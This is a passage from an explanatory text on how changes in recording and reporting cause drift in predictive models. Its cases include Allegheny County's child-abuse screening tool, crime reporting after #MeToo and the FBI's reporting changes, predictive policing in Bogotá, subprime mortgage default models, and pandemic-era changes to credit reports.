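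King County, Washington, commissioned its own tool, the Personal Recognizance Interview and Needs Screen (PRINS), and later an updated version. The Nebraska Center for Justice Research, which developed the tool, says in a summary of its *PRINS Report* that the tool is more accurate than the PSA and two other tools, and that its release recommendations are better than the decisions of the county's judges. A tool built for one county has a natural advantage there over one built from national data. The summary mentions no comparison of cases before and after a reform. Such a comparison would not take long, since half of the released defendants in Bernalillo County spent about 50 days or less in the community before their cases closed.

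## Changes in who reports abuse and crime

In the cases so far, officials created most of the records by arresting, charging or convicting someone. Data on child abuse and many crimes begin earlier, when a teacher, neighbour or victim decides to report it. If more people report, the numbers go up even if abuse and crime do not, which is another form of recording change.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

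Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for suspected child abuse and neglect. If a caller alleges abuse or severe neglect, the county must begin an investigation within 24 hours. Staff can dismiss less serious reports, and between April 2010 and May 2016 they dismissed 52% of them. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has helped them decide. It uses county records about everyone named in a report to give each child a score from 1 to 20. According to the county's Department of Human Services (Allegheny County DHS, 2024), a score of 18 or more now makes an investigation the default if there is a child under 16 in the household. Supervisors regularly override this default.

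The dates below come from two 2019 technical reports, Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* and Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, which covers the tool's second version.

| Version | Reports in the training data | Outcome predicted, within two years | In use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
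| 1 | April 2010 to April 2014 | Foster care, or another report | August 2016 to November 2018 |
| 2 | April 2010 to July 2014 | Foster care | From December 2018 |

Version 1 combined two models. One predicted whether a child would enter foster care after an investigation, and the other predicted whether someone would report a child again after the county dismissed the first report. Staff saw whichever score was higher.

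### Pennsylvania's new reporting law

In late 2014 Pennsylvania changed its definitions of maltreatment and of mandated reporters, the people whom the law requires to report suspected abuse. More people had to report, and the number of reports rose. News stories suggested that the state hotline was understaffed and that the quality of its screening varied as a result. Both versions of the tool were trained entirely on reports made before these changes, but staff have used them to score only reports made afterwards.

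The training data includes outcomes from before and after the change. The developers ran a statistical test for a break at December 2014. If the new rules began then, a child reported in April 2014 spent the first eight months of the two-year follow-up under the old rules and the other sixteen under the new ones. During those sixteen months, more people were required to report that child again, so the same family history could imply a higher chance of another report.

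The developers checked how well their models ranked children from each year. They built each model with and without race as an input, and the county used the version without race.

| Outcome and model | AUC, 2013 reports | AUC, early 2014 reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another report, with race | 0.735 | 0.684 |
| Another report, without race | 0.721 | 0.701 |
| Foster care, with race | 0.745 | 0.759 |
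| Foster care, without race | 0.753 | 0.754 |

The developers noted the drop in the first row and suggested that the new law had less effect on an outcome as extreme as foster care. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. In the model the county used, the AUC fell by only 0.02, and the 95% confidence interval for 2014 (0.666 to 0.736) includes the 2013 figure. The developers also tested each model on a random 30% of the data from the same years as its training data, so these figures do not measure how it would perform on reports made after the law changed. And if the law had raised every child's chance of another report by a similar factor, the AUC would hardly have changed.

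The mix of reported families changed too. The tool would have given reports from 2013 an average score of 13.5 and those from 2015 an average of 13.0, a small but statistically significant fall. This is possibly because the new mandated reporters called about families with shorter histories in the county's records, which would be covariate shift.

In January 2017 the developers rebuilt the models with newer data, saw no improvement in the AUC and kept the old weights. This is weak evidence about the law's effect, because the newer data added only three months of reports, from April to July 2014. Version 2 used reports from the same period and followed the children's outcomes to the end of July 2016. When it went live, its newest training case was more than four years old.

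### What the second version left out

Version 2 no longer predicts whether someone will report a child again, and Vaithianathan and colleagues give several reasons for the change. A high score on that outcome could reflect a custody dispute in which relatives kept calling, and hotline staff found that high-scoring cases often did not seem to need an investigation. Calls to the hotline are also the most racially disproportionate step in the process, so a model that predicts calls gives too much weight to Black children. These reasons are unrelated to the 2014 law, but dropping the outcome also removed the part of the tool that depended most directly on who calls the hotline.

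The developers also removed inputs that were now recorded differently. Version 1 had used records of welfare benefits and mental health diagnoses. The benefit records no longer matched those it was trained on, and diagnoses were now defined and grouped differently in the county's data, with no key for translating old categories into new ones. Version 2 therefore omits the benefit records and keeps only broad facts about mental health care, such as whether and how recently a person had received any. This loses information, but using an input whose meaning differs between training and use can be worse than leaving it out.

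### When schools closed

In March 2020 schools closed, teachers stopped seeing most children in person, and reports of abuse fell across the United States. In the training data for version 1 of Allegheny County's model, schools, doctors, courts and police together had made 42% of reports, so losing one of these groups would noticeably change the reports the county received.

The closures could affect scores long after schools reopened. Many of version 1's inputs, such as the number of earlier reports with confirmed findings, covered the previous 90, 180, 365 or 548 days. For a child reported in mid-September 2021, the 548-day window reached back to mid-March 2020. If the later versions kept such windows, their inputs could show no earlier reports either because the child had been safe at home or because no teacher had been there to notice a bruise.

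The pandemic also complicates the evidence on the tool's effects. The county's 2024 review compares decisions from January 2013 to June 2016 with those from July 2019 to December 2020, when a third version of the tool was in use. The second period includes about nine months of the pandemic. Among the highest-risk reports, the gap between the shares of Black and white children whom the county investigated fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. The estimate allows for other changes by using the racial gap in reports that the tool does not affect as a comparison. This comparison removes the effect of anything that altered both kinds of report equally, but not the effect of a change in who called that altered one kind more than the other.

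### Does the tool predict harm or the county's response?

Opponents argue that such tools learn from a system that already treats racial groups differently, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023). A child can enter foster care only after someone has reported the family and officials have acted. Two children in equal danger may therefore have different outcomes in the data if one lives among people who call the hotline more often. Parents, lawyers and social workers in a 2022 study also feared that the tools would widen surveillance of families. But according to the county's review, many of that study's concerns "did not appear justified" and the tool has narrowed racial gaps.

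Vaithianathan and colleagues accept that a model like theirs might predict the system's response instead of the underlying danger. To check, they linked the scores to records from the children's hospital that most local families use. For version 2, the odds of a later hospital visit for an abusive injury were 1.46 times as high after a high-risk report as after other reports. They also looked at cancer, which abuse doesn't cause, and concluded it had no strong link with the score.

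The injury result is good evidence that the score is related to real harm. The cancer check is less reassuring because, for children who were not Black, the odds ratio was higher for cancer (1.68) than for abusive injuries (1.60), although cancer is rare and the estimate is imprecise. The score may partly reflect how often families use hospitals. The test also does not address drift, because it pools many years and cannot show whether a score of 18 meant the same level of danger before and after the law changed.

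The county's current page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says the score estimates the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". The 2024 review says, more exactly, that the tool estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home.

### Sex-crime reports after #MeToo

A cultural change can alter reporting without any new law. In a tweet on 15 October 2017, after the allegations against the film producer Harvey Weinstein, the actor Alyssa Milano encouraged people who had experienced sexual harassment or assault to write "Me too" on social media. Levy and Mattsson (2024), in *The Effects of Social Movements*, measured what happened to police reports in 31 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

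A study of the #MeToo movement compared reports of sex crimes with reports of other crimes, before and after October 2017, in countries where the movement was strong and countries where it was weak. The study measured the movement's strength by how often people searched for it on Google that month. In the first six months, reports of sex crimes rose relative to other crimes by 13% where the movement was strong and by 2% where it was weak. The study's main estimate of the movement's effect, based on the difference between these two increases, is about 10%.

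The design rules out many other explanations. A general rise in crime would also have affected other offences, and a worldwide rise in sex crimes would have appeared in both groups of countries. The main estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057), but the same researchers also found an increase in FBI data from the United States. It was 9% in the first six months and still about 8% two years later. In the 2025 version of the paper, Levy and Mattsson rely mainly on the simpler comparison between sex crimes and other crimes, and again find an increase of about 10%.

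A model fitted to reports from before October 2017 would therefore have predicted too few in 2018. It could also have misjudged what happens after a report. In the FBI data, sexual assault reports that led to an arrest rose by 4%, while those that did not rose by 10%. Before the movement, 20.2% of reports led to an arrest. Applying the two increases to that figure gives

(20.2 × 1.04) ÷ (20.2 × 1.04 + 79.8 × 1.10) = 19.3%

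so a model that predicted arrests from reports would have become slightly too high, even as the number of arrests went up.

The change may also have been more gradual than these results suggest. *Measuring Crime Reporting and Incidence*, a study of large American cities by Gauthier, found that victims had been reporting more sex crimes for years before October 2017. Levy and Mattsson see a similar upward trend in their data and subtract it, so their 10% covers only the increase beyond that trend. A developer who allowed only for that 10% would miss the gradual rise in reporting.

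### A wider definition of rape

For more than 80 years, the FBI defined rape in its national statistics as "carnal knowledge of a female forcibly and against her will". From January 2013, a new definition covered victims of either sex, dropped the requirement of force and included penetration with an object. According to VICE's *One Violent Crime in the US Keeps Trending Up While Others Drop*, the FBI estimated 85,141 rapes in 2012 under the old definition and more than 113,000 in 2013 under the new one. That is an increase of about a third. In its *Rape Addendum* (2014), the FBI calculated that the new definition alone could raise the count by as much as 41.7%, so the increase is not evidence that rape became more common that year.

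An analyst who knows about this change can account for it fairly easily, because it has a date and the FBI estimated its size. #MeToo also has a date, but researchers had to work out its effect afterwards.

### The FBI's new reporting system

On 1 January 2021 the FBI retired its Summary Reporting System and began accepting crime data only through the newer National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS). Police agencies had about five years' notice, but participation is voluntary and many were not ready. About 7,000 of the country's 18,000 agencies, covering about 35% of the population, were missing from the 2021 data, according to The Marshall Project's *The Problem With the FBI's Missing Crime Data* (2022). The New York City and Los Angeles police departments were among them. CNN (2022) reported that only 2% of California's agencies and two agencies in Florida sent any data.

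Many other agencies submitted data for only part of the year. The Brennan Center's *Understanding the FBI's 2021 Crime Data* reports that a full year of data was available for just over half the population, compared with more than 95% in earlier reports. The FBI filled the gaps with estimates, which showed murder up by about 4% and violent crime down by about 1%, but neither change was statistically significant.

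For 2022 the FBI accepted data in the old format again, but The Marshall Project (2024) found that a quarter of the population was still missing from the data. Coverage has since recovered. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) uses data from 17,075 agencies covering 96.2% of the population, including every city of a million people or more. The new system alone now covers nearly 90%, according to News From The States' *Preliminary FBI data shows sharp drop in violent crime*.

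The old and new figures are not comparable even with full coverage. If someone robbed and killed a victim, the old system counted only the murder, while the new one counts both crimes. A police department's robbery figures can therefore rise when it switches systems, even if the number of robberies stays the same.

### When 1,000 incidents become 400 reports

Some police departments use models that predict where crime will happen and send patrols there. Suppose that district A has 1,000 thefts a year and that victims report 30% of them. After the police open an online reporting page in A, victims report 40%. District B has 1,200 thefts a year and no such page.

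| District and year | True thefts | Reporting rate | Reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, first year | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| A, second year | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| B, both years | 1,200 | 30% | 360 |

Theft in district A appears to have risen by a third. In the first year, a model that ranks districts by reports correctly sends patrols to district B. In the second year it sends them to A, although B still has 200 more thefts. Retraining the model on the newest data would not help, because those data cause the error.

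The reports alone cannot reveal the mistake, because

reports = true incidents × reporting rate

and 400 reports could come from 1,000 thefts at a rate of 40%, from 1,333 at 30% or from 800 at 50%. An analyst who knew the new rate could divide by it and recover the 1,000. One who still used the old rate would get 1,333.

If reporting had risen to 40% in both districts, B would have had 480 reports to A's 400, and the patrols would have stayed in the right place. An even change in reporting makes forecasts of the amount of crime inaccurate but doesn't change how places rank, while an uneven change can affect both.

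### Hot spots in Bogotá

A common criticism of predictive policing models is that training them on arrests sends police back to the places where they already make arrests. Companies that sell the models have responded by pointing to victims' reports, and PredPol, one of the largest sellers, said it did not use arrests at all. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested whether using victims' reports avoids the problem.

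They simulated six years of crime in Bogotá, Colombia, using a survey of about 10,000 residents to set the rates for each of 19 districts. The share of residents who had been victims of a crime in the past half-year ranged from 5% to 18%, and the share of victims who told the police from 13% to 33%. The researchers then fitted a model similar to PredPol's, in which the expected rate of crime at a place and time is

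λ(x, y, t) = μ(x, y) + Σ g(t − tₖ, x − xₖ, y − yₖ)

Here μ is the usual level of crime at that place. The sum adds a temporary increase for each recent crime k nearby, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. Unreported crimes add nothing to the sum. Each day the model marked 50 squares, each of one square kilometre, as hot spots.

When the model had data on every crime, it gave each district about the right number of hot spots. When it had only reported crimes, Usaquén, which had the highest rate of victims and the lowest rate of reporting, received 20.4% of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, received 126.1%. A square in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy for the model to select it as a hot spot. A much simpler model, based on a moving average of past crimes, had similar errors.

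The reporting rates in this simulation differ between districts but never change over time. A change over time would work through the same mechanism. If Usaquén's residents began to report as often as Kennedy's, the model would send many more patrols to Usaquén, and the police might conclude that a crime wave had begun. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which simulates Baltimore, cannot show this effect because it applies one fixed reporting rate to every neighbourhood, which it lists as a limitation.

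The changes described earlier would affect a place-based model in different ways. After #MeToo, it would treat the rise in reporting as a rise in sex crimes, especially in politically liberal areas, where Levy and Mattsson found a larger effect in the United States. They found similar effects across racial and income groups, so the model might not have changed much in how it ranked neighbourhoods with different racial or income profiles. The new definition of rape would make the forecast for rape jump everywhere. In a model that adds up all violent crimes, it would also move hot spots towards places where the newly included offences are common. The gap in the 2021 data would not affect a city that trains a model on its own files. But if a developer pooled national data and treated missing agencies as zeros, the model would be trained on figures in which crime vanished from New York and Los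 Angeles and then came back.

### Telling reporting from behaviour

Victim surveys are the most direct check on changes in reporting, because they ask people about crimes whether or not they told the police. *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Remrey and Tinney, 2026) compares the US National Crime Victimization Survey with police figures. Akpinar and colleagues cite results from the survey showing that victims reported 63% of robberies but only 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. If police figures rise while the survey's count of victims stays level, reporting has probably changed.

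Such figures are hard to get for small areas. The American survey publishes its reporting rates only for the whole country and for urban, suburban and rural areas. Even Bogotá's survey would include only about 60 victims per district if its 10,000 respondents were spread evenly, and the margin of error on each district's reporting rate would be about 10 percentage points either way. In the theft example, a margin of only 4 points around the true 40% would put the estimated number of thefts anywhere from 909 to 1,111.

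Knowing each district's exact reporting rate would not be enough to correct the predictions. When Akpinar and colleagues divided the model's predictions by the true district rates, most districts got about the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong squares. Dividing by the rate scales up every square in a district by the same factor, but the unreported crimes are not spread so evenly.

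Survey answers can drift as well. Levy and Mattsson think that #MeToo made people more willing to tell an interviewer about a sex crime, or widened their idea of what counts as one, so they also used other evidence. Police records in eight American cities include the dates of both the crime and the report, which let them look only at sex crimes committed before the movement began. Reports of these crimes rose strongly, and the movement could not have affected how many had already happened. They also compared surveys from 2015 and 2019 at 21 American universities, using surveys that carefully defined each kind of misconduct. The share of victims who told a university programme rose by 5 percentage points, while the share of students assaulted in a year fell by 1.4 points. The campus result has no comparison group and does not concern reports to the police, but it also suggests that victims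 became more likely to report. Gauthier also used the delay between crime and report to separate changes in reporting from changes in crime, and concluded that #MeToo had increased reporting and deterred some offenders.

Where no survey exists, analysts can at least look for areas whose records look unusual. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's pattern of reports with those of similar areas. An area that stands out may have unusual reporting or unusual crime, and according to the paper, the difference is not an estimate of unreported crime.

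Child abuse is the hardest to measure, because interviewers can't ask babies what happened to them. Hospital records help, as in Allegheny County, but doctors' awareness of abuse and the codes they use can change too. Deaths and near-deaths are much harder to miss, but rare. Between April 2010 and February 2015, the county's developers found only 21 children who died or nearly died from maltreatment more than 50 days after a report, too few to show whether the danger to children had changed from one year to the next.

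## Mortgage defaults and changing credit reports

In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, models that predict loan defaults badly underestimated defaults on American subprime mortgages, which go to borrowers with weak credit records. Such models should be easier to keep accurate than most of the tools described so far, because a missed payment depends less on judgement than an arrest or a report of child abuse, and the lender learns of it within weeks. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, trace part of the error to a change in how lenders chose borrowers.

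The change came with securitization, in which lenders sell their loans to investors, usually in large pools. Lenders sold about 30% of new subprime mortgages this way in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006.

### Why the same credit score came to mean more risk

Rajan and colleagues distinguish between hard and soft information. Hard information is whatever a lender can prove to someone else, such as the borrower's FICO score, which summarizes credit history in a number usually between 500 and 800. Another example is the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a percentage of the home's value. Soft information is what a loan officer might find out but could not easily document, for example that the borrower may soon lose a job or that the appraiser has inflated the price of the house.

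Soft information takes time to collect. A lender that will keep the loan has a reason to spend that time, because it bears the loss if the borrower defaults. An investor can check only the hard information and so pays the same price for two loans with the same score and ratio. A lender that expects to sell the loan therefore gains nothing by collecting soft information.

Suppose 1,000 people with the same credit score apply for a mortgage. Of these, 800 have secure jobs and a 10% risk of default, and 200 have insecure jobs and a 40% risk. A lender that keeps its loans interviews everyone and turns down the 200, so 80 of its 800 borrowers (10%) default. A lender that sells its loans skips the interviews and accepts all 1,000, so 160 borrowers (16%) default, 80 from each group. The same score now goes with a higher default rate, although no applicant has become riskier.

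If U stands for the soft information, the default rate among borrowers with inputs X is

P(Y | X) = Σ P(U | X) × P(Y | X, U)

where the sum runs over the possible values of U. In the example, the two risks of 10% and 40% stay fixed, while the share of borrowers with insecure jobs goes from zero to 20%. If the data included job security, this would be covariate shift. To an analyst who has only the score, it is concept shift.

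In the published version of the study, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) describe the incentive slightly more broadly, as one to favour loans that look good on the characteristics lenders report to investors, even when other facts suggest the borrower is a worse risk. This affects a model in the same way whether the lender never asked about the borrower's job or asked and ignored the answer.

Interest rates give some evidence that lenders stopped using soft information. In 1997, differences in credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3% of the variation in the rates that subprime borrowers paid. By 2006 they explained 50%. The spread of rates among people with the same score also narrowed, by about 6.8% a year for scores below 600 and 2.5% a year for higher ones. The faster narrowing at low scores fits the theory, because an interview should matter most when the score is poor.

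### Testing an old model on newer loans

The study covers about 2.9 million subprime loans for home purchases, from a commercial database that included over 90% of the subprime loans lenders had sold. Rajan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to predict default within 24 months, using 267,511 loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold about 35% of subprime mortgages on average. The inputs were the FICO score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, type of loan, any penalty for early repayment, and whether the borrower had fully documented their income and assets.

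They then applied the model, without changing its weights, to loans from 2001 to 2006, when lenders sold about 70% of them. The predicted rates below are the actual rates minus the average errors in the study.

| Year of loan | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Error (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
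| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

For loans made in 2006, actual defaults were more than four times the prediction. Even this understates the gap, because the data end in May 2008 and the later 2006 loans had less than 24 months to default.

The model rated the borrowers of 2006 as safer than those of 2001, partly because their average FICO score was higher (636 compared with 611). A lender that checked only whether its mix of scores had changed, as the population stability index does (see *Detecting drift*), would have found an apparent improvement.

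The errors were largest where soft information should matter most. Among loans from 2006, a FICO score 70 points lower was associated with an error about 8 percentage points larger, and a loan-to-value ratio 10 points higher with an error about 2 points larger. Rajan and colleagues also compared borrowers with and without full documentation, refitting separate models for each year using all earlier loans. The two groups had nearly the same error for 2001 and 2002, but for 2006 the predictions were 20.1 percentage points too low for borrowers with little or no documentation and 9.8 points too low for those with full documentation.

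The researchers tested whether a model would do badly on any year outside its training data. They fitted models to poorly documented loans from the late 1990s and predicted defaults on similar loans from 1999 and 2000, before the large rise in securitization. The errors were 0.9 and 1.0 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

The design is awkward because lenders had sold every loan in the database, including those from the 1990s. The study therefore compares years in which a lender had a good chance of being left with any given loan to years in which it did not. It has no figures on how many loans each lender sold. Anything else that changed steadily over the same decade could produce a similar pattern, so the study's credibility depends heavily on how well it accounts for other explanations.

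### The Lucas critique

Rajan and colleagues present their result as a case of the Lucas critique. As the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains, the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns in past economic data are a poor basis for policy because a new policy will change those patterns. The usual example is the relation between inflation and unemployment. In some periods, unemployment was low when inflation was high, so a government might try to create jobs by letting prices rise. But once employers and workers expect higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the old relation no longer holds.

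Mortgage lenders responded to a new way of selling loans, and the earlier relation between credit scores and default stopped holding. This is also performative prediction, to the extent that investors' reliance on score-based models gave lenders a reason to neglect other information about borrowers.

More data from the old period would not have helped. In the example above, a model fitted to 1,000 loans from the years of careful interviews would estimate a default rate of 10%, with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. With 100,000 such loans, the standard error would fall to about 0.09 points, but the estimate would still be 10%, while the true rate for new loans is 16%. Rajan and colleagues add that a longer history can make things worse, because it mixes in data from still other lending practices. A more elaborate model would not solve the problem either. According to the textbook,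 the models that Lucas criticized already described how an economy changes over time.

People who know about the incentive can, at least in principle, allow for it. Investors in the study's theoretical model do so by paying less for the loans. The rating agencies, which graded mortgage securities for investors, seem not to have allowed for it. The safest securities, rated AAA, lose money only after holders of the riskier ones have absorbed a certain amount of loss. Agencies that foresaw where defaults would be worst should have required a larger cushion of this kind for those pools of loans, but Rajan and colleagues found at best a weak relation between the size of the cushion and the default model's error. In November 2007, when the market for these securities was already collapsing, the agency Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults for loans without documentation by about 60%.

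*When AAA Satisfies Nothing* (2026) lists several other explanations for the failed ratings, including faulty mathematical models and issuers who shopped around for the best grade. It argues that the agencies lacked the information to reach the precision that an AAA rating promised. A record free of defaults proves little if it is short and comes mostly from good years. This would make the failure harder to fix than Rajan and colleagues suggest, but it does not conflict with their account of why the errors grew.

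### Falling house prices

The obvious alternative explanation is that house prices fell. A borrower in difficulty can usually sell the house and repay the loan while prices are rising. Once the house is worth less than the debt, selling it no longer raises enough to repay the loan.

The fall in house prices cannot explain the earlier errors. National prices first fell below their level of two years earlier in August 2007, so loans from 2004 and earlier spent their first 24 months in a rising market. The model's predictions for these loans were still 4 to 8 points too low.

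For later loans, Rajan and colleagues added the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after the loan, which no forecaster could have known. They also refitted the model each year on all earlier loans, which alone reduced the error.

| Year of loan | Fitted to 1997–2000 | Refitted on all earlier years | Refitted, with future house prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
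| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

With errors again measured in percentage points, house prices account for about 40% of the error that remained after refitting for 2005, and about 60% for 2006. Their true share may be larger, because the refitted models were based mostly on loans made while prices were rising and so had few examples of how a fall affects defaults. State averages also understate the fall in the neighbourhoods where prices fell furthest.

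Even a lender that refitted its model every year would have done worse than the middle column shows, because loan outcomes take time to observe. Fitting a model to loans from 2005 requires two years of outcomes for those loans, and these were not complete until the end of 2007, too late to predict loans made in 2006.

Another possibility is that lenders accepted riskier borrowers because securitization had made funding cheaper. But then lenders should have charged those borrowers more, and the spread of interest rates among borrowers with the same credit score should have widened, but it narrowed. Borrowers might also have learned to inflate their credit scores. If so, their scores should have dropped soon after they got the loan, especially among people with low scores. In a second dataset, however, such drops were more common among people with high scores.

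The fall in general interest rates is a more serious problem. In the model, a higher rate on a loan predicts a higher risk of default, but market mortgage rates fell by about two percentage points between 2000 and 2003. With the study's weight of 0.231 for fully documented loans, a two-point drop multiplies the predicted odds of default by e^(−0.46), or 0.63. A borrower's predicted risk would fall from 12% to 8% just because rates had fallen for everyone. This may explain some of the underprediction in the early 2000s, but not, by itself, why the errors later grew so much faster for borrowers without full documentation.

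### Default models after the crash

Private securitization largely disappeared after 2008, but default models remained unreliable, which suggests that securitization was not the only cause. In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) used millions of mortgages of all kinds from 2004 to 2016. They fitted a model to each year's loans and tested it on every other year's, comparing the predicted and actual numbers of defaults.

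A model fitted to home-purchase loans from 2006 predicted 37% too few defaults for 2007, and one fitted to loans from 2007 predicted 363% too many for 2015. Knowing the future path of house prices, interest rates and unemployment helped, but the 2006 model still predicted 12% too few defaults for 2007, and a model from 2009 predicted 42% too many for 2015. Random forests, which average many decision trees and can fit more complicated patterns, usually did worse than logistic regression.

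A small deposit raises the risk of default far more just before house prices fall than while they rise, so its weight as a predictor changed along with the overall default rate. Among purchase loans from 2007, borrowers who put down almost nothing were about 18 percentage points more likely to default than those who borrowed less than 60% of the home's value. Among loans from 2016, the difference was 0.9 points. The overall default rate fell by a factor of about 6.5 between those years, from 11.8% to 1.8%, while the difference between the two groups fell by a factor of 20.

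Kiefer and Mayock consider the securitization theory unsatisfying because models also failed without securitization. Their evidence shows that the theory cannot be a general explanation, but it is weaker as an objection to the original study. Their data start in 2004, so they do little to explain why a model from the 1990s underpredicted defaults in 2001 to 2003, when house prices were rising.

They also found that training on a mix of good and bad years made logistic regression more stable, though it did little for random forests. Old data can help in this case because booms and slumps recur, so data from an earlier slump gives a model some information about the next one. It doesn't help in the same way with a lasting change in how lenders choose borrowers, because no earlier period resembles it.

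### Missed payments that did not appear

What credit reports include has changed since 2020. American lenders report their customers' payments to credit bureaus, which compile the credit reports used to calculate scores such as FICO. The CARES Act, a pandemic relief law of March 2020, kept some missed payments out of these reports. If a lender agreed to let a borrower postpone payments on an account that was up to date, it had to keep reporting the account as current.

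From March 2020 until the autumn of 2023, the federal government also suspended payments on the student loans it held. For a further year, borrowers owed payments again, but the government did not report missed ones to the credit bureaus. These two periods affect a model differently. During the suspension, borrowers had more money each month, so their behaviour could change along with their records. The following year brought a change in recording, because people were falling behind and their credit reports did not show it.

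Reporting resumed in the last quarter of 2024, and loans could reach 90 days late from early 2025. The New York Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, shows the effect in its *Quarterly Report on Household Debt and Credit* (2026), which uses an anonymized national sample of credit reports. The middle column below combines figures from the New York Fed with the latest one from Farrington (2026), in *New York Fed*. Each is the share of student debt that became at least 90 days late over four quarters. The last column gives an estimate for each quarter alone, assuming the 0.70% for 2024 was spread evenly over the year.

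| Quarter | Newly 90 days late, past four quarters | Estimate for the quarter alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q4 2024 | 0.70% | 0.2% |
| Q1 2025 | 8.04% | 7.5% |
| Q2 2025 | 12.88% | 5.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 14.26% | 1.6% |
| Q4 2025 | 16.19% | 2.1% |
| Q1 2026 | 10.86% | 2.2% |
| Q2 2026 | 7.83% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2026 | 7.72% | 1.4% |

The published series seems to show trouble building throughout 2025 and easing in 2026, but the quarterly estimates show a burst in the first half of 2025 and a much lower, fairly steady rate since. Someone who had paid nothing since late 2023 could first appear as seriously late in that burst, more than a year after they stopped paying.

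Between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, the same measure hardly moved for credit cards (7.18% to 7.13%) or car loans (2.96% to 2.95%). It nearly doubled for all household debt, from 1.70% to 3.26%. Student loans are only about 9% of that debt but account for nearly nine-tenths of the increase. Fox Business' *New York Fed finds credit card and auto loan delinquencies remain elevated* also describes the student-loan figures as distorted by the return of reporting.

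The total amount of late student debt has kept growing because old delinquencies stay in the count. At the end of September 2026, 10.9% of student debt was at least 90 days late or in default, up from 9.4% a year earlier. Across all household debt, 5% was in some kind of trouble. Derby (2026), in *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter*, describes that level as similar to the period before the pandemic.

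### What a model learns from the pause

Missing delinquencies can distort both the outcome a model is trained to predict and the inputs it uses. A model fitted to student-loan delinquencies recorded in 2024 would predict that about 0.7% of balances would become seriously late in a year, but the figure for 2025 was 23 times as high. A model retrained on 2025 data would then predict too high a rate, because that year included a one-time backlog. The figure for the four quarters to September 2026 was less than half that of 2025.

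The inputs matter to all kinds of lenders, because car dealers and card companies also check whether an applicant has missed student-loan payments. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a credit card, and 900 of them pay their student loans while 100 do not. Of these applicants, 5% of those who pay their loans will default on the card, compared with 30% of those who don't.

| Reporting | What the credit report shows | Applicants | Card defaults |
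| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | No missed payments | 900 | 45 (5%) |
| Normal | Missed payments | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Paused | No missed payments | 1,000 | 75 (7.5%) |

A model trained before the pause assigns everyone a 5% risk during the pause, so it predicts 50 defaults when there are 75. A model trained during the pause assigns everyone a 7.5% risk, which gives the right total but doesn't distinguish the two groups. When reporting returns, this second model overestimates the risk for the 900 people with clean reports. Its training data also has no examples showing what a missed student-loan payment means for default risk. In practice the errors would be smaller, because many people who stop paying one debt also miss payments on others that lenders still report.

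Credit scores have the same problem because they are calculated from the same reports. A borrower whose missed payments went unreported kept a higher score than their full history justified, and could lose many points in 2025 without any change in behaviour.

In the first quarter of 2026, the New York Fed switched from Equifax Risk Score 3.0 to VantageScore 4.0 in its household debt report. An analyst who joined the old and new scores into one series could mistake the change in formula for a change in borrowers.

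### Medical debt

The three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, removed paid medical debts from credit reports in July 2022 and unpaid ones under $500 in April 2023. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued a rule that would have removed the rest. A federal court in Texas struck it down that July, before it had taken effect. The decision left the bureaus' own limits in place, so larger unpaid medical bills could still appear, although several states have passed laws against reporting them.

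In the first quarter of 2026, 5.0% of consumers had a debt with an outside collection agency on their credit report, according to the New York Fed. That figure covers all kinds of debt except the medical bills that the bureaus no longer list, so comparing it with figures from before 2022 would exaggerate any improvement in people's finances.

The removals change the default risk associated with a collection entry. Suppose that half the people with one entry on their report owed a small medical bill and had a 10% risk of default, while the other half owed something else and had a 20% risk. A model trained on those reports would estimate a 15% risk for anyone with one entry. After the medical bills are removed, everyone who still has an entry is in the 20% group. The people with medical bills now look the same as people who never had a debt in collection, even if they still owe the hospital.

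## Hospital models when records and treatment change

Models that predict hospital deaths and complications go out of date because treatment improves, hospitals change how they store their records, and a new disease can change which patients are in hospital. This happens even though deaths, like missed loan payments, are recorded quickly and with little room for judgement.

### Heart surgery and EuroSCORE

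EuroSCORE estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, using facts such as age, heart function and the type of operation. Its developers used data on 19,030 patients from 132 centres in eight countries, collected between September and December 1995, according to *Cardiac surgery risk prediction using ensemble machine learning* (2023). Surgeons used the original score for about a decade.

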